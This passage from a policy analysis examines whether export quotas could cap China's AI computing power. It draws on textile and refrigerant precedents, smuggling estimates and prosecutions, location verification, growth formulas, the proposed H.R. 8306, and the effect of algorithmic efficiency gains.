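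The 1998 charge against the trouser quota was just 518 dozen, and that quota had reached 2.4 million dozen by 2004. All American charge-backs from 1994 to 2001 totaled $139 million, roughly 1% of US textile and clothing imports from China in 2002 alone. GAO noted that officials had charged only two countries, China and Pakistan, in the previous decade, partly because they had to prove the goods' true origin.

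The last large case came in July 2008, when CBP announced that more than 1,000 containers of Chinese clothing had entered in 2006 and 2007 under the names of 11 other countries, according to Textile World's *Customs Finds Illegal Chinese Apparel Shipments* (2008). They held more than 4 million dozen garments, worth over $80 million. An importers' association called the amount insignificant and the announcement political. The amount was small next to the quotas, which allowed about 131 million dozen garments in 2006, not counting socks, but it includes only the shipments CBP found.

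The bigger weakness was that the quotas were due to end in less than six months, so there was little quota left to subtract from. A charge-back deters cheating only if the exporting country expects to need its future quota.

### Smuggled refrigerants

The Montreal Protocol assesses compliance by country rather than by factory. Each government reports its production, imports and exports of ozone-depleting chemicals every year, and reviewers can compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports. The treaty's members agreed to require import and export licences only in 1997, after a large black market had developed.

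Developed countries had to stop producing and importing new CFCs for most uses by 1996, while developing countries could continue until 2010. Recycled CFCs remained legal everywhere. Many American cars still had air conditioners that needed CFCs, so smugglers could buy new CFCs cheaply abroad, declare them as recycled and sell them at a large profit. Estimates of the amount smuggled worldwide in the mid-1990s range from about 16,000 to 38,000 tonnes a year. Demand fell as drivers scrapped their old cars.

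Europe had a similar problem with HFCs. The European Union cut its HFC quota sharply in 2018, and prices rose. The Environmental Investigation Agency compared customs data with the quota and estimated that illegal imports that year had the warming effect of about 16 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or roughly 16% of the quota. In 2021 it estimated that illegal trade was 20% to 30% of legal trade. The agency campaigns for stricter enforcement, and its figures are uncertain, but they suggest that smuggling could cancel much of a scheduled cut.

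Importers in Europe reported their totals after the year had ended, so customs officers at ports had no running balance to show whether a company had any quota left. An EU regulation adopted in 2024 required a link between customs systems and the quota register.

Governments can also check compliance with the ozone treaty by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Computer chips leave no trace in the air, so estimates of chip smuggling depend on court cases, journalism and trade records.

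### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate, puts the total smuggled to China by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 13 times a country's allowance under the Diffusion Rule.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling to China from both ends of the supply chain. At the export end, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total for allegations that might be false and chips that might not have reached China, and raised it for undiscovered smuggling, which gave an estimate of about 530,000.

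At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sold. Selling these chips is legal in China, so sellers advertise, and in 2024 newspapers counted between 70 and 100 of them. Sales per seller were much harder to estimate, so the model uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with higher sales for a few months in 2025. After adjusting for buyers who avoided this market, Epoch AI arrived at about 700,000 chips. Its final estimate combines this figure with the one from the other end.

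Most of the uncertainty is about what share of smuggling investigators and journalists discover. Suppose 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. If those were 80% of all the smuggled chips, the total would be 250,000, but if they were 10%, it would be 2 million. Nobody has measured this share for chips. Epoch AI used a middle value of 25%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

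Other researchers have reached similar totals. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the true number could have been between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk extended that estimate to 2025. The table gives both figures in H100-equivalents.

| | CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
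| 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Total | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The first column's total is higher than the sum of its two rows because each figure is the middle of a separate range. The agreement between the columns is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the largest smuggling case, the $3.2 billion gap is enough to buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may be innocent, because countries often record origin and destination differently, and not every server contains AI chips. The check also works only if the Chinese government keeps publishing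 the data.

Smuggling may have slowed since then. Epoch AI noted that prosecutors had disrupted several large operations and that the American government had loosened its limits on legal sales. Black-market demand appeared to fall when the government lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025.

### Prosecutions and the Megaspeed affair

The largest criminal case involves Super Micro Computer, an American server manufacturer. In March 2026 officers arrested a co-founder and two colleagues. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, prosecutors allege that they diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers through Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025, using false documents and dummy equipment to get past audits. In the indictment, prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China, and suggest that most of the rest did too. Epoch AI assumes in its model that at least half of the $2.5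 billion worth reached China.

In a separate case that month, officers arrested three people accused of ordering 750 servers, worth about $170 million, and falsely certifying that the equipment was not going to China. Prosecutors still have to prove most of these allegations. One of the few cases with a guilty plea involved 1,776 H100s, less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of the whole trade.

Megaspeed, a data centre operator based in Singapore, is under investigation but has not been convicted of smuggling. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia found equipment with only about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. The other 50,000, mostly newer models, would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. They may have gone to China or to sites Nvidia did not inspect. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility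 that none were smuggled.

This was effectively quota accounting, since someone compared imports with the stock on site and found a gap. But the comparison came late, and Nvidia had a financial interest in the result. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified about the affair to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it", and blamed companies several steps down the supply chain, according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. Senators also asked about his past relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang said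 he had not believed that the executive worked for Chinese intelligence and had not shared confidential information.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said the company had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). In June 2025, Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to after Megaspeed blocked some inspections. Huang claimed to have learned of this only later. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after closed hearings that Nvidia had probably had the controls of a video game chip company.

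At the hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also accused the Commerce Department of approving Nvidia's exports and cited reports that the department had silenced investigators looking into Megaspeed. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records the accusation. The committee has scheduled testimony from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for 17 December and authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear.

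### Who does the checking

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse licences, penalise companies and bar them from receiving American technology. Its officers also carry out end-use checks, visiting buyers abroad to see whether goods are where they should be. BIS made about 1,500 of these checks in total in the 2023 fiscal year, covering all kinds of controlled goods. In 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, the region through which prosecutors believe most of the diverted servers passed. American officers need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a site in China.

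Textile inspectors had the advantage that illegal clothing had to enter the United States, where customs officers could stop it and the importer had to prove its origin. Smuggled chips leave the United States, often legally, and change hands in countries where BIS has few powers. The Chinese government has no reason to stop them at its border.

Companies could do more of the counting. Huang promised a new chief compliance officer, a board committee to oversee export controls, and tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. But if customers can choose whether to run the software, it will mostly track the honest ones. Governments of transit countries can also help. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. BIS could compare those figures with its own export records, as American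 officials once compared visas with customs declarations.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let officials check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. In one version, a trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a code that only it can produce. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away.

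Suppose BIS has licensed chips for a data centre in southern Malaysia and times their replies to a server in nearby Singapore. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply in 10 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is not in Shenzhen. A slow reply proves much less, because networks get congested, and a chip that does not answer may be broken, in storage or in China. Officials would still have to investigate, but they could focus on the chips that replied slowly or not at all.

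The method depends on keeping each chip's secret code secure. It cannot reveal who is using the chip, so a Chinese company that rents computing power in Malaysia would pass every check. It would not cover the chips already in China unless their owners agreed to install the necessary software.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips and make exporters report suspected diversion. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over chip sales to China, similar to its power over arms sales. Both have bipartisan support, but neither had become law by early December 2026. Warren blamed Nvidia's lobbying for the removal of chip restrictions from the previous year's defence bill and said senators were working to pass them in 2026.

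### Charging diverted chips to a quota

A charge-back for chips would reduce a country's quota by the number of chips smuggled into it. IAPS expected the January 2026 rule to allow China 890,000 chips. If each counts as one H100-equivalent, subtracting Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling, 660,000, would have left China with 230,000. Subtracting the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million, would have put China 710,000 over its quota.

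In practice, officials could charge against the quota only the smuggling they could prove, as with textiles. They would also need to measure the quota in total processing performance (TPP), because the January rule sets a separate limit for each product and smugglers often deal in other products. The Chinese government would also have to care about losing quota. In 2026 it held its companies' purchases far below the limit, so losing some of the quota would have had little effect.

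Officials can make up for the smuggling they miss by deducting more than one chip from a country's quota for each smuggled chip they discover. If they discover a share p of smuggled chips and deduct m chips for each, the country loses an average of p × m chips of quota per chip smuggled. Smuggling stops increasing the country's supply only when p × m reaches 1. With Epoch AI's middle detection rate of 25%, deducting three chips for each one discovered gives 0.75, so the country still gains a quarter of a chip for each one smuggled. Officials would need to deduct four, or ten if they discovered only 10% of smuggled chips. They would also need to act quickly, because the country can use a smuggled chip for years before losing any quota for it.

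Officials could instead count the chips against the quota of the country they passed through. Malaysia has more reason than China to care about losing quota, because its data centres depend on American chips. The textile agreement similarly let an importing country impose new limits on a transit country if there was evidence that it was involved in the evasion.

But a few cases could use up a whole quota. If investigators proved that Megaspeed's missing chips had gone from Malaysia to China, the charge against Malaysia's quota would be about 111,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice its allowance under the Diffusion Rule. Charging triple would bring that to nearly seven times the allowance. Honest Malaysian companies would lose their supply because of one foreign operator.

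Malaysia no longer has a published quota from which officials could deduct diverted chips. Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, the Commerce Department can respond to countries that tolerate evasion with measures such as import restrictions. This puts similar pressure on a government without requiring officials to count the diverted chips, but it leaves more room for arbitrary decisions. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026), the rule does not set out the evidence against each of the five countries for which it added licence requirements.

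### When a few crates matter

The Chinese clothing that CBP traced in 2008 was worth about $80,000 a container, while the servers in the $170 million case were worth about $227,000 each. A smuggler can therefore afford to spend far more on hiding one AI server than on hiding a container of clothing.

The remote-access rule's threshold of about 750 H100s equals 94 servers with eight chips each. These servers weigh about 12 tonnes before packaging, so a single lorry could carry them. If customs officers reviewed one shipment in 1,200, as they did with textiles, they would almost certainly miss that shipment. Missing the same share of clothing would hardly have affected an American factory.

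Chips are easier to follow in other ways. Manufacturers can give each one a serial number, and officials could keep a register of the owner and location of every chip licensed for export. An inspector who found an H200 in China could then check whether it had arrived under the quota. Large numbers of chips also need a building with a lot of electricity, and they stay there for years, whereas shirts are scattered among shops within weeks. Repeated checks on data centres would therefore be more useful than opening crates at ports.

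Even with good records of legal sales, officials would know only part of what a buyer had received, because those records leave out smuggled chips. Raising an 890,000-chip quota by 10% adds 89,000 chips, which is much less than the gap of about 1.3 million between the low and high ends of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

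## Whether a baseline-and-growth formula could cap compute

The textile quotas typically grew by 6% a year. New AI computing capacity more than doubles each year, so a 6% allowance, though generous for textiles, would be negligible for chips. An allowance that kept pace with the market would let a buyer import nearly a hundred times the baseline by the fifth year.

### Three growth allowances over five years

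Suppose the US government caps China's imports of AI chips at 1 million H100-equivalents (15.8 billion TPP) in 2026 and raises the cap every year until 2031. The 2026 cap would be slightly more than the 879,000 chips the Commerce Department had approved for Chinese companies by May.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States. If both figures hold for 2026, the world will end the year with 52 million H100-equivalents and the United States with 37.4 million, about 23 million of them added that year. The baseline quota would then equal 4.3% of the capacity the United States adds in 2026.

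These inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It also converts chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers instead of by TPP, though the two methods usually give the same ratio.

The table shows each quota in billions of TPP and as a share of American capacity additions. It assumes that these additions grow 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as new capacity worldwide. The worldwide rate is down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

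| Year | Quota growing 6% a year | Share of US additions | Quota growing 2.5-fold a year | Share of US additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 (baseline) | 15.8 | 4.3% | 15.8 | 4.3% |
| 2027 | 16.7 | 1.8% | 39.5 | 4.3% |
| 2028 | 17.8 | 0.8% | 98.8 | 4.3% |
| 2029 | 18.8 | 0.3% | 247 | 4.3% |
| 2030 | 19.9 | 0.1% | 617 | 4.3% |
| 2031 | 21.1 | 0.06% | 1,543 | 4.3% |

With the textile allowance, the quota would rise by a third while its share of American additions would fall by almost 99%, so by 2029 the quota would be close to a ban.

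The third option is to set each year's quota at 4.3% of the compute the United States adds that year. If growth stays at 2.5-fold a year, this gives the same volumes as the faster schedule. But growth will probably slow. At that rate, the United States would add 2.2 billion H100-equivalents in 2031. At the H100's efficiency, those chips would draw about 1,570 gigawatts, more than three times the country's average electricity use today. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but the savings probably aren't large enough to sustain this growth.

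Epoch AI already sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. It also forecasts slower growth for Nvidia, whose output it expects to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, or about 2.1-fold a year. The next table shows the 2031 quota, again in billions of TPP, if American additions grow more slowly than officials expected.

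| Actual growth in US additions | Quota growing 6% a year | Quota growing 2.5-fold a year | Quota fixed at 4.3% of US additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 21 (0.06% of US additions) | 1,543 (4.3%) | 1,543 (4.3%) |
| 2.1-fold a year | 21 (0.14%) | 1,543 (10.4%) | 645 (4.3%) |
| 1.5-fold a year | 21 (0.8%) | 1,543 (56%) | 120 (4.3%) |

A schedule based on today's growth is therefore the riskiest of the three. If American growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, the schedule would let China import more than half as much compute as the United States was adding. Officials could revise the schedule, but exporters and the Chinese government would already have planned around it. A fixed share requires no growth forecast, but like any moving baseline, it gives exporters no known limit to plan around.

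### Flow against stock

All three versions limit yearly imports, but the buyer can keep using working chips from earlier years. Under the 6% allowance, the annual limit in 2031 is 1.34 million H100-equivalents, but a buyer that used its full quota every year from 2026 through 2031 would have imported 7.0 million. How many of those would still be in use in 2031 depends on how long chips last.

Epoch AI measured how long developers keep using a chip design to train the largest models. For five designs released since Nvidia's V100, the median time from release to the last such model was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. A buyer who gets a chip two years after its release therefore has less time to use it at the frontier. But chips can run finished models, or train smaller ones, long after that. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts their useful life at only one to three years because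 better chips arrive so quickly, but Goedecke, a software engineer who reviewed the evidence, found signs that it is longer. In February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed that the business had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

If the capped buyer scraps each chip after four years, its imported stock at the end of 2031 is 4.9 million H100-equivalents instead of 7.0 million, or 30% less. The same rule would shrink the US stock by only about 2.5% if US additions grew 2.5-fold a year, because nearly all the chips would be new. Of the 1.34 million H100-equivalents the capped buyer may import in 2031, 1.06 million would replace those it bought in 2027.

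If chips last about four years, a slowly growing cap on annual imports eventually limits the buyer's total stock to about four years' imports. If they last eight years, the same quota supports nearly twice the stock. A government that cared about the total could cap the stock directly, but it would need to know how many chips the buyer had scrapped, which customs records do not show.

### Chips the quota would not count

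China also makes its own chips, mainly through Huawei. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei's total output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output measured the same way.

Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that supplies data to an AI chip's processor. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's Ascend chips use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, which is suitable for processing a user's request but not for generating the answer.

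If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, it could make around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. A quota growing by 6% a year would allow imports of 1.12 million that year, more than doubling the supply China could get from Huawei alone. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei might make 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. The quota would then add only 7% to 11%, so it would matter most in its early years.

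Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which don't appear in Chinese import records. ChinaTalk estimated this remote access at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), much of it in Southeast Asia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million and considers the low end more likely if press reports are accurate. The high end is an estimate of all the computing power available for commercial rent, which is the most that Chinese companies could be renting.

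ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems mistaken, because chips exchange data during training mostly with other chips in the same building, so the distance to the developer's office hardly matters. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad could be a bigger obstacle.

The next table adds these sources to the baseline quota at the end of 2026. The figure for chips already in China combines ChinaTalk's estimates of legal imports (460,000 H100-equivalents), smuggled chips (452,000) and domestic production (904,000).

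| Source | Millions of H100-equivalents | Running total | Running total as a share of US stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 quota, if China uses all of it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.7% |
| Chips in China at the end of 2025 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 7.5% |
| Huawei's 2026 production | 0.9 | 3.7 | 9.9% |
| Remote access | 1.0 | 4.7 | 12.6% |

The quota is about a fifth of the total. The true total is probably somewhat higher, because the table omits 2026 smuggling and production by other Chinese companies that year. With a quota of zero, China would still have the equivalent of about 10% of the American stock.

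### The 10% ceiling

In an August 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Representative John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), suggested capping China's total computing power at 10% of the American total. The cap would count both Chinese and American chips in China, and officials would approve or refuse licences according to how much computing power the chips would add. Moolenaar argued that earlier controls had focused too much on individual chips, and warned of "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips".

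The proposal resembles a quota set as a share of American capacity, except that Chinese production counts against the allowance. At the end of 2026, 10% of the American stock would be 3.74 million H100-equivalents. The chips in China at the end of 2025 and Huawei's 2026 production come to about 2.7 million, which leaves room for about 1 million imported chips. If Huawei made 500,000 more, the room for imports would shrink by the same amount.

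American exports would therefore shrink as Chinese production grew, although another aim of the letter is to keep China dependent on American hardware. If the Chinese government wanted to push out American suppliers, it could subsidise Huawei, and the ceiling would reduce American exports as Huawei's production grew.

Moolenaar excluded remote access from the 10%. In the letter, he proposed letting Chinese customers rent chips that met the same performance limit as exported ones, because cloud companies could log customers' activity and block attempts to train the most advanced models. If officials had counted rented chips, China would already have been close to the ceiling without importing anything more.

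### H.R. 8306

Moolenaar turned the idea into a bill in April 2026, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (H.R. 8306). It would set two separate limits for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and any others the State Department designated from a list of arms-embargoed countries.

The first limit applies to each model of chip. An exported chip could be at most 10% better than the best one that companies in these countries were making in volume, measured by processing power, interconnect bandwidth and memory. A Chinese chip would count only if its production could meet at least a quarter of those countries' combined annual demand. If no chip passed that test, officials would deny every application.

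Huawei's Ascend 950, one of its current chips, performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 8,000. With the extra 10%, an American chip could have a TPP of up to 8,800. Nvidia's H200, at about 15,800, would be far over the limit.

Even the 8,800 limit might not apply, because Huawei may not make enough of any one chip. Epoch AI's estimate includes 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, equivalent to about 380,000 H100s. Companies applied to ship 3.4 million H200s and similar chips to China. If that was all of Chinese demand, the threshold would be 850,000. Applicants may have asked for more than they needed, but even if demand was half that, the threshold would be 425,000. On these figures, the bill would ban exports of AI chips to China.

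Under the bill, American companies could sell nothing in China's chip market until Huawei or another Chinese company was supplying a quarter of it. That is hard to reconcile with the bill's statement of policy, which includes "crowding out" Chinese chips from their home market, because by then that company would have the revenue and customers that American exports were supposed to deny it.

Under the second limit, officials would presume denial of any licence that would take these countries' combined AI hardware above 5% of the amount in the United States. This total includes remote access, unlike the 10% in Moolenaar's letter. At the end of 2026, 5% would be about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, and China would have 3.7 million even if it imported none that year.

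The 5% ceiling would loosen quickly if American capacity kept growing. At 2.5-fold growth in yearly additions, the United States would have 239 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, which would put the ceiling at 11.9 million. If Huawei added 1 million a year and remote access stayed the same, China would have 5.7 million, leaving room for 6.2 million more. The quota growing by 6% would allow only 2.2 million over the same two years.

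The bill would not require officials to approve anything below the limits. But it would stop them from lowering the performance limit from one year to the next unless they told Congress in writing that a specific security threat required it. This protects sellers from sudden reversals but could make an intelligence error hard to undo. If analysts overestimated a Chinese chip one year, the limit would stay too high until officials gave Congress that justification for lowering it.

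The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) presents the annual assessment as a way to make the controls predictable and enforceable. AIP's tracker entry, *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026), lists no co-sponsors for the bill and no action after its introduction.

### Better algorithms

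A limit on hardware does not stop developers from finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed falls about sixfold a year. It puts many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that were never tested on the same ones. An earlier estimate, cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), was threefold a year.

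If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a training run that needed 1 million H100s in 2026 would need about 130 in 2031. If it improves threefold a year, the run would need about 4,100. Five years is a long time to extrapolate, and some improvements may work only in very large training runs. But even one year of sixfold progress would help the buyer far more than a 6% growth allowance. At that rate, officials would have to cut the buyer's total computing power by 83% a year to prevent it from training a better model each year.

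Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit speed performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so about 32,000 of them could complete a 10^26-operation run in that time. A buyer with the full baseline quota of 1 million could do 30 such runs at once, though it might lack Anthropic's methods.

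Other evidence from Anthropic supports this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to AP, METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. METR cautioned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks.

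Computing power is still important. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need chips to test new methods. If AI systems increasingly do that research, a company with more chips can also run more of those systems.

How well a cap works depends largely on whether officials want to keep the buyer below some absolute level of capability or behind the United States. If a dangerous capability needs 100 times more computing than the buyer has, algorithms that improve sixfold a year would bring it within reach in about two and a half years, even with no new chips, so a cap could only delay it. But if both countries adopt the same improvements, the ratio between them stays the same, and the country with 5% of the chips can still do roughly 5% as much. The ratio would change if one side kept its best methods secret, or if the other stole them.

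Hardware improvements that TPP does not measure also weaken the cap. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. If a capped buyer's chips improved in the same way, a quota that allowed no growth in TPP would still let it run about 1.8 times as many agents each year as the year before.

### Ceilings in international agreements

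Proposed international agreements often set an absolute limit, so algorithmic progress affects them more directly than it affects a limit on one country's share. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations in every participating country. It would also move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities.

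Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about five years to perform the 10^24 operations that the ceiling allows, so a small unmonitored group could not easily reach it. After a year in which algorithms became six times more efficient, however, the same chips could train an equally capable model in ten months. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient algorithms, though this research would be much harder to police than chips.

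*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that as algorithms improve and hardware gets cheaper, inspectors have to monitor a growing share of the world's chips to detect training at the same level of capability, unless they monitor nearly all of them from the start. An export quota has the same weakness, since a number of chips that officials once considered too small to matter can later be enough to train a model at that level.

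These ceilings would bind the United States too, so they could limit the most capable systems anywhere, whereas an export quota can only slow the buyer.

### The case for a cap

A country with far fewer chips can serve fewer users, run fewer agents and test fewer ideas, whatever algorithms it uses. As an example of the current gap, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. A cap could keep American exports from closing that gap, even if it could not keep Chinese developers from training good models.

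A cap would also restrict hardware that China cannot yet replace. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete the run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek's models also generated most of their text on Western hardware, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

Sellers would benefit from knowing the limit in advance. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China after the October 2022 controls, and the US government restricted both a year later. Nvidia then released the H20, and Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million before the government restricted that too. Each time, Nvidia had spent money developing a chip it could no longer sell freely in China. Under a quota set in total processing performance (TPP), it could have planned for a known amount of computing power and chosen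 which chips to sell within that limit.

That benefit also depends on the buyer's government. An American schedule would not have helped Nvidia when, as the Institute for Progress reported, Chinese regulators barred purchases of its H20 chips, ostensibly to promote domestic ones.

### The case against

The most familiar objection is that a cap would drive Chinese customers to Huawei. Some evidence supports this. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei overtook Nvidia, at least by rated speed, as the main source of new AI computing power in China after official H20 sales stopped. As more developers use Huawei's chips, they also find faults in its software, which helps Huawei improve it.

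Over the next two years, though, memory supply will probably limit Huawei's output more than demand will. Chinese factories cannot yet make the HBM Huawei would need to meet extra demand, so a tight cap should add little to its output before 2028, although higher prices might give it more money to invest. As memory becomes easier to get, demand will matter more, and a quota that keeps out American chips could then help Huawei much more. This argues for a cap that loosens over time, but a fixed 6% growth allowance would not loosen relative to a market growing this fast.

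Disagreement about the data is a more serious problem for any ceiling that counts Chinese chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China's share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at 15%, based on a sample of 500 systems. Epoch AI later used customs records to estimate that China had about 10% of all AI computing power added since 2022. King estimates that China will own less than 5% as much computing power as the United States in 2026. These figures measure different things, and officials would have to choose one measure to apply a ceiling of 5% or 10%. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its Chinese data cover only verified systems and should be treated as a minimum.

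ChinaTalk's estimate of the compute that China owns or rents has a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. The width of that range, 3 million, is 8% of the American stock at the end of 2026, which is more than the 5% ceiling in H.R. 8306. A companion article, also titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated the total from how much Chinese companies use AI. It found a minimum of 558,000, and reached 2.8 million by assuming that the average chip is busy only 20% of the time. Its match with the first article's figure of 2.8 million therefore depends heavily on that assumption.

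Estimates of Huawei's production differ just as much. Moolenaar's letter cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that it made 800,000. Part of the difference may be because many of Huawei's chips that year contained processors made by TSMC in Taiwan. Under H.R. 8306, officials would have to exclude chips fabricated abroad when they set the performance limit but include them when they calculated China's total.

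Finally, officials could struggle to update the rules fast enough. H.R. 8306 would give them a year to set the first limits, and they could not change the metrics until two years after the first assessment. At the current rate, new computing capacity grows more than sixfold in two years, and by then developers may care about a chip feature that the metrics leave out.

Even a quota that officials reset every year would lag behind growth if it were based on the previous year's figures. If American additions grew 2.5-fold, a quota set at 4.3% of the previous year's additions would allow only 1.7% of the current year's. Officials could avoid that only by forecasting growth again or adjusting the quota during the year.

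## Capping software whose use is hard to observe

An export quota can limit how many chips a buyer has, but a buyer who imports one copy of a program can make as many more as it likes. Suppose a government allows exports of 1,000 copies in the first year and 10% more each year after that. The buyer needs only the first copy, so neither the baseline nor the growth allowance limits how many copies it can use.

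### Why counting copies fails

Someone who started with one copy of a program and doubled the number of copies once a day would have more than a million after 20 days. Files cross borders over ordinary network connections without passing through customs. The copies are identical, so an inspector who found one could not tell whether it came from a licensed sale. A seller can hide a different mark in each copy it sells, and may then be able to tell which customer leaked the program, but not how many copies now exist.

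Even an accurate count of copies would reveal little about how much the software is used. One copy on a server can serve thousands of people, and many other copies may sit unused. With some software, a single use is enough to cause harm. An attacker may need to run a program only once to shut down a hospital's computers, and a company that has used design software to finish one chip can manufacture that chip by the million.

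Officials can count something harder to copy than the software itself, such as the keys that unlock a program or the time a customer spends on the seller's computers. They can also ignore the number of copies and limit how powerful the software is, as the US government did with encryption.

### Key length as a limit on strength

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and each extra bit doubles the number of combinations an eavesdropper must try to be sure of finding it. For years the US government generally allowed exports only of products with keys of up to 40 bits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*.

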